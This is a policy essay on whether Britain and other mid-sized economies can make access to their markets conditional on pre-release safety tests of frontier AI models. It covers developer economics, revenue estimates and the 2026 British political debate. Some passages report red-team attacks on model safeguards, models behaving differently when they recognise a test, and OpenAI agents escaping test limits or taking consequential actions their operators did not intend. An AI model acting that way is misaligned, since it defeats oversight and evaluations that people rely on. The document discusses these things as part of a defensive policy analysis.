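# Making access to a national market conditional on safety tests of AI models before release: how it works and what limits a mid-sized economy

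## What it means to make a country's market conditional on safety tests

A market-access condition is a rule that a product must meet a stated requirement before a company may offer it in a country. Most countries have long required official approval before medicines, airliners and cars can be sold. A similar rule for artificial intelligence would require a pre-release test, in which testers examine a new model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before the public can use it.

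A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable general-purpose models. These frontier developers answer first to their home government, that of the country where they have their headquarters. A mid-sized economy is a rich country with a few per cent of world output and few or no frontier developers under its own control, such as Britain, Canada, Italy or South Korea. Britain counts even though DeepMind began in London in 2010, because Google bought the company in 2014. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) write in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that Britain lacks the United States' direct influence over the AI industry, the European Union's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. The British government cannot order a laboratory in California to stop work, but it can decide what that laboratory may sell to British residents. How much it can improve safety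 this way is an open question.

### What a frontier developer sells

Most people use AI models through a website or phone app, with an account that is often free and a monthly fee for heavier use. Businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers, at a price per unit of text. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, earned 79% of its revenue from metered use and 21% from subscriptions in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

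Much of this trade passes through other companies. Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms carried 11% of Anthropic's sales in 2023 and 47% in 2025, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. A British hospital may therefore buy Claude from Amazon, or from a software firm whose product includes it, and never deal with Anthropic. A rule that covered only the developer's own app would miss most of the business. The law has to specify whether resellers, and firms that build Claude into their software, are also "offering" the model.

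Some developers release their models' weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Sacra notes that American hosting firms such as Fireworks already offer it to their own customers, and that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 on an earlier Kimi model. When other companies supply a model in these ways, the original developer may have no customers in the country and so lose nothing if it is shut out of that market.

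### What the testers do

Testers may be the developer's own staff, a contractor or a public body such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. They typically get access to a nearly finished model some days or weeks before launch. To measure its ability, they give it questions and long tasks in fields such as virology or computer intrusion, and compare its results with those of human novices and experts. They also test its safeguards by trying to trick it into giving help that it should refuse. They may also check whether the model is deceptive or tries to escape human control. The developer then receives the findings and can retrain the model, add filters or restrict who may use it.

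The public gets a model together with its safeguards, and a developer can change the safeguards without changing the model. According to Sacra, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model, but Mythos has different safeguards and is available only to approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. A test result for one product therefore does not carry over to the other. Outside customers also cannot easily confirm that the model they are using is the one that testers examined. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that lets outsiders verify cryptographically which model produced an answer without seeing the weights, but the company has no plans to deploy it.

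Passing a safety test is also weaker evidence than failing one. If testers find no dangerous ability, they may have missed one, and users will spend far longer with the model than the testers did.

A legislature that makes a safety test a condition of sale has to decide what counts as meeting that condition. It can set a procedural condition, which requires the developer to submit the model and wait for a report but allows release whatever the results. Or it can set a pass mark, which blocks the model until it meets a standard. The procedural condition costs little and gives the government information. A pass mark can also force changes to the model, but it meets much stronger resistance.

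### How the condition differs from other rules

AISI tests models under a voluntary arrangement, in which the developer chooses whether and when to submit a model and how much access to give. AISI's staff can learn a great deal and can persuade a developer to fix a flaw, but they cannot keep a model off the British market.

A licence to train takes effect before the model exists, so it can address dangers inside the laboratory as well as those that come from selling the model. But a government can license only training within its jurisdiction, and frontier developers do most of their training outside mid-sized economies. A mid-sized economy that required such a licence would mainly give developers a reason to keep their training clusters out.

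Rules on use apply to the hospital, bank or employer that uses a model. British governments have leaned towards this approach. Ritchie and colleagues describe a strategy of directing existing regulators to oversee how people use AI, without regulating the technology itself. Such a rule can forbid a bank from refusing loans based on the output of an unexplained model, but it does little about a user who breaks the law anyway.

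A market-access condition applies when a model is sold, so it binds foreign developers who want customers in that country, wherever they trained the model. How strongly it binds them depends on how much they want those customers.

### The bargain as two inequalities

A developer complies when

**profit from the market + goodwill > cost of the test + cost of delay + cost of precedent + cost of the home government's displeasure**

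Goodwill includes public contracts, a reputation for care and a friendly hearing when officials write the next rule. The test takes staff time and computing power, and carries some risk that secrets leak. Delay reduces sales. Precedent is the added expense if other governments copy the rule, each with its own forms and testers. The home government may object that foreigners are taxing its industry or prying into its technology, and that dispute may hurt the developer at home.

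For the country, a threat to close the market is credible when

**harm it expects to avoid > chance of losing the model × cost of going without it**

Here the chance of losing the model is the government's estimate of how likely the developer is to leave the market rather than comply. A developer gains by exaggerating its willingness to leave, and a government gains by exaggerating its willingness to do without the model.

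### What one market is worth

Anthropic's revenue was $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11,555 million in the second, according to the amended share-sale filing cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) also reports about $17 billion. As a rough base for calculation, four such quarters would make $67.8 billion a year. This is cautious because the company is growing fast, and Sacra estimates that sales were running at $80 billion a year by the end of October.

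It is harder to establish how much of this comes from any one mid-sized economy. Anthropic publishes shares of use, and its *Geography* page gives the United States 21.6% of worldwide activity on Claude.ai, the company's app. *Where people use Claude AI the most* (Wanyoike, 2026) lists the countries behind it on 2025 data: India with 7.2%, Brazil, Japan and South Korea with 3.7% each, and Britain with 3.2%. The figures shift within months. By November 2025 India's share was 5.8%, according to an Anthropic country brief, and an Anthropic report (2026) named Japan, Britain and South Korea as the next largest users.

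A country's share of use is a poor guide to its share of revenue, though. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), but people outside the United States account for nearly four fifths of the app's use, so foreign users bring in much less on average. The table gives two estimates for each country, both on the $67.8 billion base. The low estimate divides the foreign third of revenue among countries in proportion to their use. The high estimate gives each country the same share of total revenue as of total use, which would fit a rich country whose customers spend a little over twice the foreign average.

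| Country | Share of Claude.ai use, 2025 | Yearly revenue, low estimate | Yearly revenue, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 7.2% | $2.1bn | $4.9bn |
| Brazil, Japan, South Korea (each) | 3.7% | $1.1bn | $2.5bn |
| Britain | 3.2% | $0.9bn | $2.2bn |
| Germany, France, Canada (each) | 2.1–2.6% | $0.6–0.7bn | $1.4–1.8bn |
| Australia | 1.9% | $0.5bn | $1.3bn |

The high estimate is probably too high for India and Brazil but may be about right for Britain. Neither the high nor the low estimate accounts for Anthropic's products other than Claude.ai, and a country's programmers may spend heavily through the API while its public hardly uses the app. On these estimates, Britain provides between 1.4% and 3.2% of Anthropic's revenue. That is less than the average for the company's five largest customers, which together provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026,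 or about 5% each, according to Sacra's figures.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts its annualized revenue at about $50 billion. If Britain's share were again 3.2%, OpenAI's British revenue would be about $1.6 billion a year.

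### A test that delays one country, and a test that delays the world

Suppose that Britain requires a test of each new Claude model. The calculation needs some assumptions, and none of the following comes from a company document:

- Half of each extra dollar of revenue is profit, after the cost of serving the customer. (Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure equalled 58% of its third-quarter revenue, but that sum also paid for training.)
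- Anthropic releases two major models a year, and each test takes 30 days.
- The tests cost Anthropic $10 million per model.
- While customers wait for a new model they keep the old one, and a tenth of revenue goes to rivals.
- Goodwill is worth nothing.

A 60-day delay costs Anthropic a tenth of its British profit for that period if only British customers wait, or a tenth of its worldwide profit if it holds the model back everywhere until the British test is over.

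| Millions of dollars a year | Britain at 3.2% of revenue | Britain at 1.4% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the British market | 1,090 | 460 |
| Cost of tests | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of delay in Britain only | 20 | 10 |
| **Left after a British delay** | **1,050** | **430** |
| Cost of delay worldwide | 560 | 560 |
| **Left after a worldwide delay** | **510** | **−120** |

A delay in Britain alone costs a developer almost nothing. It cannot by itself make leaving the better choice, because a developer loses less by waiting 60 days for its British sales than by giving them up for good. All developers face the same wait, so British customers have no newer model to switch to.

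A worldwide delay costs between 31 and 73 times as much as a delay in Britain alone, because Anthropic's total revenue is that many times its British revenue. On the low estimate of British revenue, Anthropic would do better to leave the British market. The break-even number of days of worldwide delay per year is 365 times the market's share of revenue, divided by the fraction of sales lost while customers wait. Total revenue and profit margin do not affect the result. If a tenth of sales are lost, the break-even point for Britain is 117 days on the high estimate and 50 on the low one. If three tenths are lost, it falls to 39 and 17 days.

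Even these numbers assume that a developer that refuses the test loses the whole British market. If the law leaves older models on sale, the developer at first loses only the extra business that its newest model would have brought. Because a delay also costs it only that extra business, the fraction cancels out, and keeping access to the British market is worth 12 days of delay a year, or five. The potential loss from refusing grows again over a year or two as the older models fall behind.

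Customers move quickly between AI developers. Sacra reports that companies often keep accounts with both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work to whichever has released the better model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the share-sale filing, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter partly because users disliked several of its models. Revenue still rose by 47% that quarter, after 144% in the one before, and seasonal effects may explain part of the slowdown. The episode therefore supports the direction of the one-tenth assumption, but not much more. Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Pausing worldwide for one country's test would be a small case of slowing down alone.

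The developer partly decides whether a local test delays a model's release worldwide. It may want a single launch date, or testers may find a flaw so serious that the company would not knowingly sell the model anywhere until it had fixed it. With open weights, the developer cannot limit the delay to one country, because a file on a public server is available in every country on the same day. A national test of an open-weight model therefore either delays the release everywhere or comes too late. The developer may also earn nothing from downloads in the country, so the left side of its inequality is close to zero.

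The remaining considerations are precedent and the home government. If ten other countries of Britain's size copied the rule, each with a $10 million test and a local delay before release, Anthropic's costs would rise by roughly $380 million a year on the high estimate. Anthropic could afford this, but more than half of the money would go to repeating the same test. Regulators in other industries reduce such duplication through reliance, in which one regulator uses another's assessment instead of doing a full one itself, and through mutual recognition, in which countries agree to accept each other's tests or certificates. A developer that can count on either has less reason to oppose the first country that adopts the rule.

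Nobody can estimate how much the US government's displeasure would cost Anthropic, but even a small loss could cancel the company's net gain from a deal with Britain. If two thirds of Anthropic's revenue is American, a dispute with Washington would do so if it cost the company between 2% and 5% of its American sales. Washington can also make the decision for the company by imposing an export control, a rule on which technologies may go to which foreign countries or persons.

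### Bradford's five conditions

Much of this arithmetic does not apply to large markets. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for firms' tendency to apply the European Union's rules worldwide because separate versions cost more. *The Brussels Effect* (2020) sets out five conditions for it. The regulator needs a market too large for producers to give up, the capacity to write and enforce detailed rules, and the will to set stricter standards than those elsewhere. Its rules must fall on "inelastic" targets, usually consumers, who cannot move away to escape them as capital can. And the product must be indivisible, meaning that the producer cannot cheaply make one version for the strict market and another for everyone else.

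A mid-sized economy lacks market size. Capacity is less of a problem, at least for Britain, which has a public body with experience of testing frontier models. Strict standards are a political choice. The target is inelastic enough, since British customers stay in Britain. This gives a condition of sale an advantage over a licence to train, because training can move to another country.

Indivisibility applies mainly to the trained model. A developer can easily divide its apps and APIs by country, by checking the customer's location or billing address and withholding the newest model. It can also vary the safeguards, as with Fable and Mythos. The model underneath is much harder to divide, because a second version requires a second round of training and testing. This strengthens the European Union's position, since a developer that has to change its model for Europe may as well sell the changed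 model everywhere. But it can weaken the position of a country that provides 2% of revenue, because the developer may find it cheaper to leave than to change or delay the product worldwide. A small country can most easily secure changes that a developer can make locally, and those protect only local users.

Bradford also separates this effect on companies from a second one, in which foreign governments copy the rule into their own law. Even a country with a small market can have its rule copied if other governments find it worth having. This may be the main way a mid-sized economy can influence other countries, and it appears in the developer's inequality as the cost of precedent.

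### Which harms a border can stop

The first term of the country's inequality, the harm it expects to avoid, covers only harm that would otherwise come through its own market. A chatbot that is unsafe for children is one example. The child, the phone and usually the parent's bank card are all in the country, and the developer can check ages or switch off the service for residents. Some teenagers will get round the block with software that disguises their location, but most will not, so the measure would still protect most children. Bad medical advice to patients and a model that readily helps domestic fraudsters are similar cases.

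Refusing a model does not, however, protect Britain from its misuse abroad. Someone in a third country can use the refused model to design a virus and release it there, and the disease will still reach Britain. Hackers abroad can likewise use the model to attack a British power company. A British test prevents such harm only if it leads the developer to change the model for everyone, a decision that depends on the worldwide costs of the change. Refusal may even leave the country worse defended. In *Import Imperatives*, an essay on how middle powers should obtain advanced AI, Leicht expects attackers to get near-leading models through theft, tricks that defeat safeguards and open weights, so a country whose defenders use weaker models will be less secure.

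A model that a developer uses only inside its own company never reaches a market. Developers already use their models for research, including research into the next model. Rijo reports that Anthropic warned in its amended filing that it may "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatic acceleration of progress by AI. Any resulting dangers, such as theft of the weights or a system escaping its operators' control, arise before a foreign regulator has anything to approve. The developer's home government can act on them, and so can a government that requires a licence to train, if the training happens in its country.

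A government can forbid domestic firms to host an untested open model, and large firms will mostly obey, but it cannot find every downloaded copy of the weights. According to Leicht, open models are usually a generation behind the best closed ones. This gives defenders some time when a given ability is available only through companies that can refuse customers.

### When a country's threat is credible

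The figures in this example of a country's position are also assumed. Its yearly output is $4 trillion, about the same as Britain's. Losing one developer's newest model for a year, while rivals' models stay available, would cost it 0.05% of output, or $2 billion. Losing all frontier models would cost 0.5%, or $20 billion. The government puts the chance of either outcome at one in ten. Its tests would cut the yearly chance of a disaster costing the country $100 billion by half a percentage point, so the expected harm avoided is $500 million a year.

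The threat is credible against one developer, since the $500 million of harm avoided exceeds a tenth of $2 billion, or $200 million, but not against all developers together, since a tenth of $20 billion is $2 billion. If four fifths of the danger comes by routes that a national rule leaves open, such as an attacker abroad or a downloaded copy, the harm avoided falls to $100 million and the threat is not credible even against one developer.

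How much a country would lose by going without the models is the most disputed figure here. Leicht argues that the loss could be very large. Firms with inferior AI may lose to foreign rivals with only a slight advantage, as trading firms already lose to competitors who are microseconds faster, and a government without good models may be overwhelmed by filings and legal challenges that other people produce with theirs. The argument depends on forecasts of how competition will develop, which Leicht grants are uncertain. It also applies more to a long absence than to a wait of some weeks. Developers fear delay because customers can switch models easily, but easy switching also helps the country, since a business that loses Claude can move much of its work to a rival's model within days. Businesses would not have that option if every developer objected to the rule and left.

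The inequality applies when the government is deciding whether to pass the law and a developer's departure is only a possibility. Once a developer has refused to comply, the chance of losing the model rises from one in ten to certainty. The government must then weigh $500 million of avoided harm against the full $2 billion loss, and on these figures it would do better to give way. A developer that can do the same calculation will expect this and may refuse for that reason. Legislators can make it harder to give way by writing the condition into statute, so that no minister can waive it under pressure, or by giving the decision to an independent regulator. They can also reduce the loss from enforcement by blocking only the new model and leaving older ones on sale, though the developer then also loses less by refusing.

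The developer's threat to leave has the same problem. On the estimates above, a company that left Britain to avoid a purely local test would give up between $430 million and $1,050 million a year and lose its customers there to competitors that took the test. It would do so only to deter other governments or to please its own government.

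## Britain: voluntary tests and the dispute over making them compulsory

In 2023 the British government set up one of the first public bodies for testing frontier models, but it has never made the tests a condition of sale, so nobody has seen whether a developer would accept such a condition in Britain or leave. In December 2026 the business secretary and the chair of the parliamentary committee that scrutinises his department, both Labour politicians, disagreed about which would happen.

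### From Bletchley to a lapsed bill

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak's government brought ministers and AI companies to Bletchley Park. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others agreed there to work with governments on testing their next models, before and after release. The agreement set no dates, minimum level of access or penalties, so each company could later decide for itself what it had committed to.

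In the first months, AISI could not get some developers' models before release, the news site Politico reported in April 2024. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to setting a precedent for other countries. He told Politico that AI companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta dealt mainly with the American safety institute.

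Members of both Houses of Parliament wanted firmer arrangements. A Lords committee had called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. In the Commons, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up the Politico story. Its chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed, Computer Weekly reported. The committee also asked the government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish the reason, according to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*. The government can name a company with little effort and no new law, but this puts pressure only on developers that care about their reputation.

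Labour went further in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Oli Ritchie holds the party to that promise in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Labour won, and in November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law and make AISI independent of ministers.

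The bill did not appear, and Westminster Brief records a Lords debate in January 2026 in which a speaker complained that ministers had promised binding rules for that session of Parliament and had stalled. The same speaker praised AISI for checking new technology without stunting innovation. AISI's reputation may explain part of the delay, because ministers could point to its work when asked what they were doing about AI safety. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), gave a version of this answer in April in *Artificial Intelligence*, saying that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use while AISI builds up evidence about the risks.

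Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, pointed out the weakness of this answer in the Commons in May. She said AISI's analysis before release had not prevented Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. In June a peer told the Lords that the government had hesitated over AI safety because it feared impeding growth and thought regulation had damaged innovation in Europe (Parallel Parliament, 2026). When Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, ministers had still not put a bill before Parliament.

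Events that summer made voluntary arrangements harder to defend. In July, several OpenAI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, Clark's successor as chair, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Three days later, Narayan told MPs in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported agents taking consequential actions their operators had not intended.

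Narayan still doubted the need for a law. At the Labour conference that autumn he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who thought Narayan had overstated the position. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, which is different from a ban. A ban on training in Britain would also not affect a model that a company trains abroad and sells in Britain. Getty Images, for example, sued Stability AI in Britain over an image generator but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place there.

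By 12 October the minister's tone had shifted. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but put more weight on institutions with expert staff. His example was the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors after earlier laws on child labour had failed for lack of enforcement. The example also supports his critics, because those inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill without the owner's consent, while AISI has no such right to see a model.

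### How AISI tests a model

AISI has only the access that the developer agrees to give it. A tester who can only type questions into the finished product, like a customer, learns whether its safeguards hold on that day. To measure what the underlying model can do, the tester needs a version without safeguards, because a refusal may hide an ability that a more skilful attacker would reach. To find out why a safeguard failed, it helps to see how the developer set up its filters and the reasoning the model wrote while working out its answer.

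In September 2025 OpenAI described giving AISI this deeper access. AISI's staff were checking whether people could misuse ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models trained to comply with requests that the public product would refuse. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses and attacked again after OpenAI made repairs. Anthropic similarly reported that month that AISI and its American counterpart had attacked successive versions of the filters on Claude, and that one of the tricks they found had led the company to restructure its safeguards.

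This arrangement, which either side can end at any time, resembles consultancy more than inspection. The developer gets experts to attack its model for free, and AISI learns how the newest systems work.

No British law sets a minimum time for testing. The developer decides how long testers have by choosing when to hand over the model, and a company racing a competitor has a reason to hand it over late. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days for assessments that had previously taken months. Short tests are better suited to finding dangers that testers already know how to look for. Testers can run a prepared set of questions in a day or two, but finding a new way round a safeguard, or noticing that a model behaves differently when it seems to recognise a test, can take much longer.

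Deep access also raises the risk of theft if the developer copies the model's weights to a government computer, because the weights then have to be protected in one more place. The developer can instead keep the model on its own servers and let testers send it requests with the filters switched off. But the developer can then see what the testers ask, and the testers have to trust that they are testing the right model. A law that required "access" without specifying which kind would let the developer choose between these arrangements.

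AISI gives most of its findings to developers in private but publishes some, which can matter for policy. In May 2026 it reported that the length of the computer-intrusion tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and Narayan passed the figure on to MPs. The public learns less about individual releases. In 2024 the Commons committee asked AISI to disclose which models it had tested, outline its findings and say whether it had asked for changes, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. AISI had told the committee that it would not "designate any particular AI system as 'safe'" or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

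AISI cannot make a developer submit a model, repair a fault, wait for test results or report an accident. If it finds a serious danger and the company disagrees, AISI can warn ministers, but they have no power to keep the model off the market either. Ritchie compares AISI to an excellent fire alarm in a building that still needs sprinklers and fire exits.

### What two committees proposed in 2026

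The first of the autumn's two parliamentary reports, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), appeared on 14 September. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of six MPs and six peers, produced it after an inquiry of more than a year and was concerned mainly with discrimination, privacy and redress. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and software that marks out workers for discipline. The committee objected that developers pass liability on to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems, although those users are often less able to spot or prevent a risk.

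The committee called for an AI bill and a single statutory regulator that would set codes of practice and transparency requirements and could impose sanctions (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). It found that, because AISI has no statutory power, no regulator can examine a system before its release or prevent the release of one that poses unacceptable risks (Woollacott, 2026). Its 20 recommendations include a ban on systems that infer people's emotions and a duty of due diligence on both developers and the organisations that use their products (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

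The committee also proposed prior approval for high-risk activities, which is narrower than testing every frontier model. For instance, a police force might need permission for a system that profiles suspects, while the general-purpose model underneath could be sold without any. A developer would have little reason to leave the country, because a refusal would close off one line of business rather than the whole market. But this kind of approval does little to stop someone from using a general-purpose model to break into a hospital's computers.

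The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee dealt with that kind of danger two months later. Liam Byrne, a former Treasury minister, chairs it, and its eleven members are seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. It opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally questioned AISI and government officials. It published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November.

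Byrne's committee praised AISI but said that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and the company disagree about a model's safety. It concluded that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. It named ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and recommended measures to close each one. A condition of sale would address some of these gaps far better than others.

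| Gap named by the committee | What a British condition of sale could do about it |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Nothing directly; Parliament has to define them first |
| No statutory power to obtain access to models | Require access for any model on sale in Britain |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Require it for the same models |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | Very little for work done abroad |
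| No safety evidence before release | Make the evidence a requirement for sale |
| No mandatory reporting of incidents | Require reports from sellers, but officials could rarely check what happened in a foreign laboratory |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Halt sales in Britain only |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Almost nothing once a foreign company has published the weights |
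| Inadequate liability and redress | Make sellers answer for harm in Britain |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Very little for employees abroad |

A bill could include any one of three measures without the others. A right of access would let officials examine a model. A duty to provide evidence before release would require the developer to show that the model is safe enough, so testers would no longer have to prove that it is dangerous. A power to stop a model would let someone act on the results. If Parliament passed only the right of access, AISI could insist on examining a model but could not stop the company from releasing it.

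The committee noted that firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, build most of the leading models, and that Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights. It did not claim that a British law would be enough. Alongside the domestic measures, it asked for an international convention on AI safety, and it began collecting evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to obtain one.

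### Reynolds's warning about access

Speaking on BBC television on 6 December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory tests. He argued that a legal step would be counter-productive if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" as a result (Constantin 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He said no country could pass a law for this on its own, because companies develop the most advanced models first in the United States and then, after a time lag, in China (quoted at more length in Faisal 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). Constantin also reports his remark that a country with rules but no companies to apply them to is no better off than one with the companies and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing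 the risks disappear.

The remarks cover two different laws. The first would slow the development of frontier AI. Reynolds is mostly right that Britain has almost no one to regulate under such a law, because British law does not apply to training runs in other countries. The second, which he also opposed, would require a test before sale. It would apply to plenty of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell in Britain.

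Fees and waiting time alone would not give Anthropic a reason to leave Britain. On the illustrative figures used earlier, two 30-day tests a year that delayed only British customers would cost the company $30 million to $40 million, against a yearly profit from Britain of $460 million to $1,090 million. Reynolds's warning therefore depends on the other two costs, precedent and the displeasure of the home government, or on a test that delays the model worldwide. Precedent and displeasure would together have to cost Anthropic at least $430 million a year to make leaving the better choice.

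Reynolds said much of the race was about competition between two great powers, and a White House that sees AI this way may treat a British test as interference with an American asset. Britain also has a technology deal with the United States to protect. A minister may know of threats made in private, but Reynolds named no developer that had said it would withdraw.

The country's inequality shows how large the danger must be for him to be right. It compares the expected harm avoided with the chance of losing a model multiplied by the cost of going without it. Britain can lose models without passing any law, however, so the chance that matters is the extra chance that the law creates. Earlier the example put the harm avoided at $500 million a year, or $100 million if most of the danger comes by routes that a national rule leaves open. It put the cost of a year without one developer's newest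 model at $2 billion, and without any frontier models at $20 billion. The law is worth passing if it adds less than the following to the yearly chance of a loss:

| Expected harm avoided per year | Loss of one developer's newest model | Loss of all frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 25 percentage points | 2.5 percentage points |
| $100 million | 5 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |

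Reynolds's argument is weak if the law might drive away only one company, but much stronger if it might drive away all of them together. Only a decision by the US government seems likely to remove every American model at once, because companies deciding separately would each have a reason to stay and take the customers of those that left.

The committee's own report provides a check on the $20 billion figure. It cites estimates from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity, worth up to £38 billion a year in extra output. If a year without frontier models cost Britain a whole year's gain, the loss would be roughly $16 billion to $50 billion. A law that avoided $500 million of harm would then be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of such a year by less than one to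 three percentage points, depending on the size of the loss. This range probably overstates the loss, because businesses would still have older models and open ones, and much of the gain comes from learning to use what already exists.

The United States has already interrupted access to an AI model without any British law to provoke it. In June 2026, as Ritchie recounts, it blocked people outside the country from using Anthropic's Fable model after its release. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reports that in July MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that British scientists could lose foreign technology "at a whim" and wanted a plan for becoming less dependent on it. The episode may support Reynolds, since it shows that the United States is willing to cut off an ally. It also weakens his argument, because having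 no law did not protect Britain.

His statement also weakened the government's bargaining position. Developers heard the minister responsible for business say on television that losing the models would be worse than having no rule, so they learned that they could probably make this government retreat. If Parliament later passes a law anyway, ministers will have to enforce it against companies that know he said this.

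### The fear for AISI's early access

Constantin cites The Guardian's report that officials fear a new regulator could lead to AISI losing its early access to American systems. This could happen without any developer leaving Britain. A company could keep selling there but give AISI's testers, for example, a later version, fewer days, no unfiltered model and no phone support from engineers.

AISI's access is valuable enough to make this a serious drawback. AISI recently found that two OpenAI systems could break its hardest hacking test in five hours. If the government learns of such an ability before the model's release, it can prepare hospitals and power companies. In the country's inequality, the harm avoided by a law is therefore only the improvement over what AISI already achieves by agreement. If compulsory tests brought in the companies that refuse today but led the willing ones to give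 less access, that improvement could be small or even negative.

Parliament can require a company to submit a model, but it is harder to compel willing cooperation. A statute could list what AISI must receive, such as the version without safeguards and a minimum number of working days for testing. But developers would have their lawyers interpret the list narrowly, and it would become outdated as the technology changed.

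Ritchie calls this the more serious of the objections he has heard. He responds that the regulator and AISI should be separate bodies with strict limits on what they tell each other. He writes that financial regulators solved a similar problem decades ago, and that companies already trust AISI not to pass confidential information to the Competition and Markets Authority or to Ofcom, the communications regulator.

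Barring AISI from sharing its findings with the regulator would reassure developers, but it could also keep the regulator from stopping a dangerous model. Suppose AISI learns in a private test that a model gives working help with a dangerous virus, and the company decides to release it anyway. The regulator would have the power to stop the release but would not know that it should. It could run its own tests, but it would have to hire from the same small pool of experts as AISI. Alternatively, the law could let AISI pass on only the most serious findings. Developers would then have some reason to fear AISI again, though mainly those willing to release a model that AISI considers extremely dangerous.

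Ritchie also replies that voluntary access may decline even without a regulator. As models become more dangerous, companies may be less willing to share them, partly because a warning from AISI could be used as evidence of negligence if the danger came about. Washington's September 2026 request to withhold models from AISI also came when Britain had no frontier AI regulator. Officials are right that a law could damage the present arrangement, but they have less reason to assume that the arrangement will last without one.

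### Byrne on the terms of sale

Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This is legally correct, since Parliament already does so for cars and medicines. Reynolds and Byrne disagree about what would happen after Parliament set those terms.

The developer's inequality supports Byrne's position on access and safety evidence. A company that already gives its models to AISI would have little extra work under a law that required it, since its engineers know the testers and have the material ready. The new burden would fall on companies that don't. Leading developers also write long safety assessments for each major release, so a duty to submit evidence would mostly add a deadline and sceptical outside review.

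A power to stop a model's release would cost developers more. Suppose a regulator kept one new Claude model off the British market for a year while the older ones remained on sale. If a tenth of sales went to competitors, Anthropic would lose about $110 million in profit on the high estimate of its British business and about $50 million on the low one. The loss might be three times as large because competitors would be selling their own new models, which they could not do if everyone were waiting for the same test. Even then, Anthropic would lose less than if it left Britain and gave up all its profit there. The company faces a greater danger outside Britain, where customers and governments would ask why they were using a model that British experts had refused. A developer might resist the first refusal very hard for that reason.

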